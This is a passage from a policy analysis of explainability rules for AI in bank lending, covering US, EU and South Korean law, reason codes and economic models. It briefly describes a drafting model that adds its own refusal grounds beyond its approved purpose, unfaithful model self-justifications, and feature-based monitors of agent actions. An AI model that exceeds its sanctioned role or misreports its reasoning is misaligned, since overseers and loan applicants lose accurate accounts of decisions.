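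Although the guidance excludes the language model, the same footnote leaves controls for such tools to the bank's own risk management, and the agencies can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law, including Regulation B. In the bulletin, the OCC also announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Its spring risk report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), had listed "lack of explainability" among the governance problems of advanced AI.

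On November 4, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the name that an executive order gave artificial intelligence for federal purposes. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes a method that sorts each use of AI into one of four tiers. The factors include the consequences of a decision, how easily the bank can reverse it, and whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as notices of refusal.

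The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. The OCC also says that internal drafting assistance may carry less risk than a simple program authorized to make payments. A model that recommends whom to refuse is helping to underwrite, even if the bank describes its work as drafting assistance. The lower classification is more plausible for a model that only puts a scorecard's reasons into a letter that staff check.

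The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Still, it shows what examiners may look for. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) says that a bank may document what a system is for and when a person must review its output, and that examiners may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even if the output looks reasonable. An example would be a model approved only for writing letters that began adding its own grounds for refusal, however sensible they were.

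Examiners had started asking about such controls earlier in the year. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), they also wanted to know whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents. A log of the file, the draft, the model version and the officer's changes would answer much of that question, but it would not show an applicant why the draft recommended refusal.

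### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A bank may make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

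The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would be enough, because she could not have understood them.

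The court also thought it could be sufficiently transparent to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The bank's 200-run test shows this directly. At 45 percent of the limit instead of 94, the model would have recommended refusal in 31 runs instead of 188. A heat map over the words of the file would be a much weaker explanation.

The test may still not be a complete explanation. The bank would also have to describe the procedure, including which data the model received and what the officer did with the draft. An honest description would mention that 12 of the 200 drafts based on the unchanged file recommended approval. If the bank or its supplier objects that such information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

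All this applies only if the decision is solely automated, but relying on an officer's signature to avoid these requirements is risky. In an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right when the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a draft that officers almost always approve could count as the decision.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, closes much of the gap for consumer loans. It lets a consumer ask for a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, including its logic and its effect on the decision. This right also covers partly automated assessments, so a bank must give the explanation even if an officer reviews every draft.

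### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by use, and it classes those intended to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task can be exempt from this class, and that exemption might cover a model that turns a scorecard's reasons into a letter. It does not cover systems that profile people, such as a model that uses someone's finances to predict whether they will repay.

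Article 13 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The developer must also supply instructions on its accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain an output. These instructions describe the system and go to the bank, not the applicant. Article 13 comes closer than any other provision of these laws to regulating how developers build models, but it prescribes no type of model or method of explanation. A developer could argue that test results and a good interface for running altered files are enough, and the text alone would not rule that out.

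A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess borrowers may itself become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to produce the documentation it might have expected to get from the chatbot's developer.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An officer's involvement doesn't remove this right. For the drafted refusal, the bank would explain that the model recommended it, an officer approved it, and the main element was the use of existing credit. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for consumer loans.

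The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are, so in practice the right it grants probably won't apply until then either.

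Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested a model, tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties don't require a developer to explain individual outputs, so the bank can't expect the developer to supply the reason for a refusal.

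### South Korea, and advice from Basel

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists loan screening as an example of "high-impact" AI. Operators of such systems must prepare a way to explain the final result and the main criteria behind it, and to give an overview of the training data. They must also arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures, so the Act combines all three kinds of demand. The duty to explain applies only as far as is technically feasible. For the drafted refusal, a bank could offer the results of its test as the main criteria. It could also argue that its model permits no better explanation. US law does not accept that argument for the reasons in a refusal notice.

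The Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Managing Explanations* by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues in 2025. They observe that most financial authorities have no explicit rule on explainability, but that guidance on model risk implies models should be explainable. They acknowledge that post-hoc techniques can be inaccurate and unstable, and propose letting banks with other safeguards trade some explainability for better performance, with tighter limits where a model determines how much capital a bank must hold. The proposal is advice to regulators and doesn't bind banks.

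### No rule prescribes the model

None of these texts requires an inherently interpretable model. They differ in how fully the bank would meet their requirements by giving its tested reason, high use of existing credit.

| Rule | Kind of demand | Status in December 2026 | Would the tested reason satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Reasons for a decision | In force | Yes, if the model's factors really decided the case |
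| CFPB circulars (US) | Reasons for a decision | Withdrawn | No longer a test to meet |
| Model-risk guidance (US) | Evidence of control | Issued, not enforceable, excludes generative AI | Doesn't cover the drafting model |
| OCC framework (US) | Evidence of control | In use by examiners, not binding | In part; examiners may also look for limits, records and oversight |
| GDPR (EU) | Reasons for a decision | In force | Probably, with a description of the procedure |
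| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Reasons for a decision | Applies from 20 November 2026 | Probably, with an account of the logic and its effect |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Information about a system | Postponed to December 2027 | No; it requires transparent design and instructions |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Reasons for a decision | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 | Probably, with an account of the model's role |
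| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | Information about a system | In force | Not relevant; the duty is the developer's |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | All three | In force | In part; the bank also needs an outline of the training data, oversight and records |

The answers in the last column hold only if the bank has run the test. Relying on an untested chain of thought, or on the model's justification of its own draft, would put the bank at risk under every rule that requires reasons, because such text is often unfaithful. The bank also has to run the test on the applicant's own file, because she is entitled to the reason in her case.

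Regulation B can bar a bank from using a particular black-box model for credit decisions, even though the rule doesn't mention such models. If the bank can't find out which factors led to a refusal, it can't write a lawful notice. It could still use the model to write the letters and go back to a scorecard for the decisions.

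## What would strict explanation rules do to the methods firms choose?

Under most current rules, a bank could keep its language model and give the applicant a tested reason. A stricter law might leave it less choice. Under the classical explainability requirement, a lender states the main reasons for each decision in terms of its inputs. Suppose a legislature extended this requirement to every generated output that seriously affects someone, such as a recommended refusal or a suggested diagnosis, and made firms show that their stated reasons were faithful. How firms would respond is uncertain, but credit scoring offers some evidence because US lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s.

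### Credit scoring as a natural experiment

McBurnett (2019), in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, describes the usual practice, which is to report the top four reasons why an applicant did not get the best possible score. Scorecards based on logistic regression supply these reasons almost for free. Each column $i$ has a single weight $\beta_i$, so the amount an applicant loses on it is

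$$\beta_i(x_i^* - x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $x_i^*$ is the best one. The loss is the same whatever else is in the file.

An ordinary neural network has no such weight for each column. According to Equifax's *How Neural Network Models Put Financial Services Within Reach*, the obstacle to using networks for credit risk was the assumption that they could not produce reason codes. When Equifax launched its own solution in March 2018, it called explaining the basis for an outcome "a necessary regulatory requirement" (Equifax, 2018). Equifax sells the solution, so it has an interest in stressing the problem. But card companies had used neural networks since the 1990s to detect fraud, where they didn't have to give anyone a notice of reasons, which suggests that the rule did make a difference.

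Equifax's solution, patented that December (Equifax, 2018), forces the network's output to move in only one direction as each input rises. *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020) says that the method does this by removing "negative paths". Suppose the share of the credit limit in use affects predicted risk through two neurons. The weights into and out of neuron A are 2 and 3, so their product is +6, and those for neuron B are 1 and −4, which gives −4. Heavier use then raises the predicted risk in files where only A is active and lowers it in files where only B is active. If the developer removes the negative path through B, and every neuron's activation rises with its input, heavier use can never lower the predicted risk.

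The lender finds the reasons for a refusal by replacing one value at a time with the best possible value and recording how much the score improves. The constraint ensures that this replacement never lowers the score. It also rules out models in which paying off a little debt lowers the score, which caused the problem in the impossibility theorem for SHAP. The requirement thus led Equifax to constrain the direction of each value's effect, which reason codes depend on, but the size of the effect still depends on the rest of the file, and nobody can follow the whole network by reading its weights.

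*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), a vendor study, tested the method on data from the United States and Europe. It reports that constrained networks always produced logical reasons, while unconstrained models and a simpler stand-in model produced illogical ones that would mislead consumers. However, an illogical reason may be faithful to the model. If an unconstrained network does score someone higher for taking on debt, a report of that effect is accurate, and the fault lies in the network. The constraint makes the explanation more sensible by changing the model it describes.

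Lenders and credit bureaus now have several ways to combine machine learning with reason codes. Equifax's *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring* describes a constrained neural network used in its One Score in Australia. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) lists free software that imposes the same restriction on boosted trees. It also describes a project with real data in Spain's regulatory sandbox, where firms test new products under supervision. CIO Dive reported around 2018 that FICO used AI to sort customers into similar groups and then to build more accurate scorecards, which keeps the final step readable.

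A strict rule would probably disrupt other fields more than it disrupted lending. Scorecards are cheap, and on consumer credit data, additive models came within 0.004 of the best black box in AUC, so lenders gave up little by obeying. A hospital that wants a model to summarise scans and notes has no equally good scorecard to use instead.

### Five possible responses

| Response | Conditions that favour it |
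|---|---|
| Return to a simpler model | The relevant facts fit in a table, and the loss of accuracy is small |
| Keep the black box and attach a post-hoc explanation | The rule accepts tested reasons, and the firm can rerun the model cheaply |
| Confine the generative model to steps the rule does not cover | Another method can make the decision |
| Invest in an inherently interpretable model | The rule rejects tested reasons, no simpler model will do, and many customers share the cost |
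| Leave the market | The remaining profit does not cover any of the other options |

The amount of proof a rule requires can change which method a firm chooses. A bank that refuses 100,000 applicants a year might test each refusal by running its model 200 times on each of four versions of the applicant's file. At an assumed cost of one cent a run, the tests would cost $8 per refusal, or $800,000 a year. At the published cost ratio, a Parity Transformer would add about $70 million to the price of a $10 million model, enough to pay for these tests for 87 years. But if the rule required the bank to test every combination of ten facts, each file would have 1,024 versions. Testing would then cost $2,048 per refusal, or about $205 million a year, and the bank would look for a different model or a more efficient test.

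The bank also needs enough control over the model to repeat its runs. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) notes that some hosting companies will not release their models or sampling settings. In that case, it advises banks to delegate less to the model or run one on their own machines.

Most lenders would probably find it easiest to let a scorecard decide and use the language model only for drafting. But the model can then influence decisions at a stage the rule doesn't cover. Suppose it summarises each file for a loan officer and leaves out the applicant's explanation for a late payment. The officer refuses the loan and truthfully cites the late payment, but might have approved it if the summary had included the explanation.

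An interpretable generative model makes more sense for a developer than for a single bank. If 500 banks shared the extra $70 million, each would pay $140,000. Even then, the readable parts would have to supply the kind of reason the law requires, which the Parity Transformer's features don't do by themselves.

If regulators enforced the rule well, firms would most likely use simple models for decisions based on records and keep generative models for drafting. Some services with no simple substitute would close or never launch. If regulators enforced it badly, many firms would probably let the model write its own justification, because that is the cheapest option and readers cannot tell by reading it whether it reflects how the model reached its decision. These are forecasts, and the second depends on how often anyone checks the justifications.

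### Restrict the model or check a summary?

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, asked whether a regulator should limit lenders to models simple enough to understand completely. The alternative is to allow complex models and check a simple summary of each. Their economic model works as follows:

1. The lender wants to predict repayment with the smallest average squared error.
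2. The regulator has a somewhat different goal, such as good predictions in a recession or a smaller gap between ethnic groups.
3. The regulator can't take in a complex model. She sees only a linear regression of its predictions on a few columns.
4. She sets the coefficients that this regression must have, and the lender may choose any model that meets them.

They also assume that the regulator knows the patterns in the data as well as the lender does, so she knows which coefficients to demand. The lender then follows her preferences on the columns in the summary and its own on everything else.

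Suppose, with invented figures, that people with a home-equity line of credit are 2 percentage points more likely to repay on average but 5 points less likely in a recession, and that the regulator cares only about recessions. If the regulator's summary of the lender's model covers only past defaults, the model will add 2 points to the predicted chance of repayment for a home-equity line, 7 more than she wants. If she bans the model from using home-equity lines, it will add nothing, which is only 5 points too high. The ban is better unless home-equity lines are valuable in combination with other data. But if her summary covers home-equity lines, she can require the model to subtract 5 points for them and let the lender keep the complex model.

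In general, when the two sides want different predictions for the same people, checking a summary is better for the regulator if

$$\text{unexplained part of } (f_L - f_R) \;<\; \text{unexplained part of } f_R$$

where $f_L$ and $f_R$ are the predictions that the lender and the regulator would prefer. The left side is the disagreement that her summary misses. The right side is what a simple model misses of her ideal. She should therefore choose the columns that best reveal the disagreement, which may differ from the ones that best describe the model overall. Blattner and colleagues call the first kind of summary targeted and the second agnostic.

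They tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 input variables, and the simple ones were linear regressions with five. In one test, the regulator wanted to reduce the difference in scores between minority applicants and others.

| Lender's model | Average squared error | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
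| Complex, no restriction | 0.093 | 4.5 points |
| Simple | 0.110 | 1.8 points |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.103 | 0.9 points |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.103 | 0.0 points |

With the targeted summary, the complex model had a smaller error and a smaller gap than the simple one. A second test concerned recessions. In good economic conditions, the unrestricted complex model approved 897 of every 1,000 people who would repay and 534 of every 1,000 who would default. The simple model approved fewer of those who would repay (882) and more of those who would default (632). These figures partly reflect the researchers' decision to add 50,000 rejected applicants and assume that they always repay in good times and always default in bad ones.

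The comparison understates how well simple models can perform, because a lender's scorecard typically uses more than five columns and isn't limited to straight lines. On another set of credit card data, the gap between a linear model and the best model was about ten times the gap for an additive model with curves. If a simple model performs almost as well as the best one, the right side of the inequality is close to zero and there is little reason to use a complex model. But an additive model with 518 curves may be too complex for a regulator to understand.

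A more basic limit is that the summary, which describes the model's average behaviour to a regulator, doesn't give an applicant the reason the lender refused her. The results support replacing a duty to explain individual decisions with a different kind of supervision, but they don't show how a lender could comply with that duty.

### Can free explanations harm consumers?

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, assumed that explanations cost nothing to produce and do not reduce accuracy. They still found that requiring full explanations could leave everyone worse off because of competition.

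Two firms sell a similar product, such as a loan. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in which style of explanation suits them. One firm might say "you would have qualified with $5,000 more income", and the other "your income is $4,000 below average". If a customer's preferred style is a distance $d$ from the one a firm offers, the benefit from buying is

$$\theta q - p - t(1-\xi)d$$

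plus a fixed amount. Here $q$ is quality, $\theta$ is how much the customer values it, $p$ is the price and $t$ is the cost of a badly suited explanation. The rule sets $\xi$, the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full. Each firm then chooses its quality, which costs it $\beta q^2$, and after that its price.

More explanation makes the style matter less, because even a customer who prefers the other style learns enough. The firms become closer substitutes and have to compete on price. When they differ in style and offer equal quality, the equilibrium price is $t(1-\xi)$ and each firm's profit is

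$$\frac{t(1-\xi)}{2} - \frac{1}{144\beta}$$

The first term is the price multiplied by half the market, and the second is the cost of quality. If $t$ is $144 and $\beta$ is 1/144, each firm spends $1 on quality for every customer in the market.

| Level of explanation | Price | Average cost of a badly suited explanation | Profit of each firm per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $144.00 | $36.00 | $71.00 |
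| 50% | $72.00 | $18.00 | $35.00 |
| 90% | $14.40 | $3.60 | $6.20 |
| 98% | $2.88 | $0.72 | $0.44 |
| 100% | $0.00 | $0.00 | −$1.00 |

Customers gain with each row of the table until the firms start to lose money. The firms then leave, and customers have nothing to buy. The break-even level here is 98.6 percent. Under the paper's formulas, it never falls below about 97 percent for other values of $t$ and $\beta$ when the firms use different styles. This part of the argument therefore weighs against requiring literally complete explanation, but it has little bearing on a rule that requires four reasons.

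Even that warning is doubtful. At 100 percent, customers lose nothing from a badly suited explanation, so $t$ drops out of the customer's benefit. One firm could then offer high quality and the other low quality. The paper's formulas for that kind of market give profits of $7.11 and $3.56, so neither firm would need to leave the market. Mohammadi and colleagues rule this outcome out when $\beta t$ is larger than $4/(9\xi)$, as it is here, but that condition doesn't seem to follow from their formula for the customer's benefit. This needs to be resolved before anyone cites the result in a policy debate.

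The model also gives some support to regulation, since total welfare is generally at least as high under the best compulsory level of explanation as under the best voluntary one. In the example, though, firms left to themselves would each explain 97.2 percent, so compulsion would add little. The model also counts an explanation as good if customers like it, even if it is plausible but false. It therefore leaves out the main problem with explanations of language models.

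### Hinton's objection

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be a "complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do either. Someone who hires an employee relies partly on gut feelings, and would have to make up a story if forced to give reasons. Hinton preferred that regulators judge systems by how they perform, for example by testing them for bias.

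His comparison fits text generation particularly well. In another interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he describes a writer who, halfway through a sentence, thinks of the next word without knowing why. The writer's later explanation probably has "some element of truth" but is incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave this kind of explanation when it described carrying the one in its addition.

However, the comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Hinton's. US law already requires reasons when a loan officer makes the decision, even though the officer may have had a gut feeling too. Legislators evidently thought imperfect reasons were better than none. A bank can also test a model in ways it can't test an officer. It can run the model 800 times on altered copies of one file, whereas an officer would remember the first copy. And a quirk in a model affects everyone who applies, rather than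 the few hundred applicants one officer handles. These differences justify stricter requirements for models where the requirements are easy to meet. They don't help where no short list of reasons exists, so Hinton's objection remains strong in those cases.

### Rudin's proposal

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The strict version avoids much of the conflict with Blattner and colleagues because it rules out black boxes only where they perform no better than an interpretable model.

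For text generation, whether Rudin's test would permit a black box depends on how the task is defined. A scorecard and a letter template can refuse a loan and state the reason, so if that is the task, the test would bar the language model from the decision. But no interpretable model performs as well as the best chatbots at answering any follow-up question from the applicant in her own language, and even Steerling is much worse than comparable open models at following instructions. If the task is to answer such questions, the test would permit the black box, so a firm that wanted to keep its chatbot would have good reason to define the task broadly.

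Whether an interpretable model qualifies depends as much on the standard of comparison as on the task. If it has to match the best model available, it may never qualify, because ordinary models keep improving, but it may qualify soon if it only has to write letters that meet a fixed standard. A firm that has never tried to build an interpretable model can also honestly report that it knows of none that is equally good. The milder proposal handles this problem better than the strict one because it requires the firm to try to build one and publish the result.

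### What banks and developers are working on

Recent work in banking points more to monitoring than to explaining each output. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at Barclays, proposed using the internals of language models to meet regulators' demands for interpretability. They acknowledged that few firms did this but predicted that it would become vital.

A sequel with the same main title, by Tatsat and Shater (2026), applies the idea to AI agents, language models that can call tools such as a payment system. Just before the agent acts, a sparse autoencoder turns its hidden states into features. One small classifier then estimates from these features whether the task needs a tool, and another rates the risk of the next action as low, medium or high. A bank could use the ratings to let an action through, send it for review or block it. Tatsat and Shater tested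 the method on two open models with benchmark data. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed them about it in October for the trade publication Risk.net, in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*.

Tatsat and Shater gave up some accuracy to get a list of named features. A classifier that reads the hidden states directly predicts better, but an auditor cannot see which features triggered a warning. Switching off the top features on the list changes their monitor's verdict, which shows that the monitor relies on them, but Tatsat and Shater caution that the agent itself may not.

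That caution is justified. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that in one realistic configuration, acting on 77 percent of the features that seemed to match a concept could mean acting on noise. It advises against letting any feature trigger an automatic action without a causal test, and recommends repeating the test whenever the autoencoder is retrained. A bank that used such features in a refusal letter would need to run and repeat the same tests.

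Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has also changed its priorities, from fully understanding how networks work to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less by reading the text. This work may produce better tools for investigating a model's reasons, but its purpose is to catch dangerous behaviour, and a law that required four reasons for every refusal would need something different.

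### Testing, records and appeals

Opponents of strict rules usually propose substitutes for explanation. Whether a substitute works depends on what the explanation was meant to do. The reason for a refusal can help an applicant find a mistake in her file and learn what to change before she applies again, and it can help others discover unlawful grounds for refusal.

Testing is better than stated reasons at finding unlawful grounds, such as nationality, that a refusal letter would not mention. Tests can also locate the source of a problem. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends rerunning a task with the document search switched off, or with fixed results in place of a tool's real output. If the wrong reason disappears when the search is off, the bank should repair the search, not the language model. But an applicant learns nothing about her own case from a good average result unless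 the bank also tests her file.

Documentation is useful mainly when it lets someone repeat the decision. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* argues that general descriptions of a model and stored prompts aren't enough, and that institutions should keep the model's weights, the exact data that passed through each tool, the random seed and the thresholds in force. With these, a bank could rerun a disputed case a year later and change one fact at a time, which even a complete set of policy documents would not allow.

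Rules about process can easily produce paperwork instead of explanations. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the old US guidance on model risk led banks to invest heavily in validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. When the agencies replaced it in April, the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, so US supervisors are moving away from detailed instructions.

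Validation is more valuable when the validators are independent and can change how the bank uses the model, which *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) calls effective challenge. The paper also warns that if a bank compares an AI agent with its old manual validation process, the agent may get credit for improvements that came from digitised records and ordinary automatic tests.

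A right to appeal is a poor substitute for a stated reason, because an applicant usually needs the reason to appeal effectively. Suppose the model misreads a bank statement and records that an applicant uses 94 percent of her credit limit, when the true figure is 49. If the refusal letter cites the 94 percent, she can find the mistake in a minute. If it mentions only her right to appeal, she has to guess what went wrong, and a reviewer who looks at the same extracted figure will probably confirm the refusal. The reviewer would have to check the original statement to catch the error, which an officer with 96 seconds for each file is unlikely to do.
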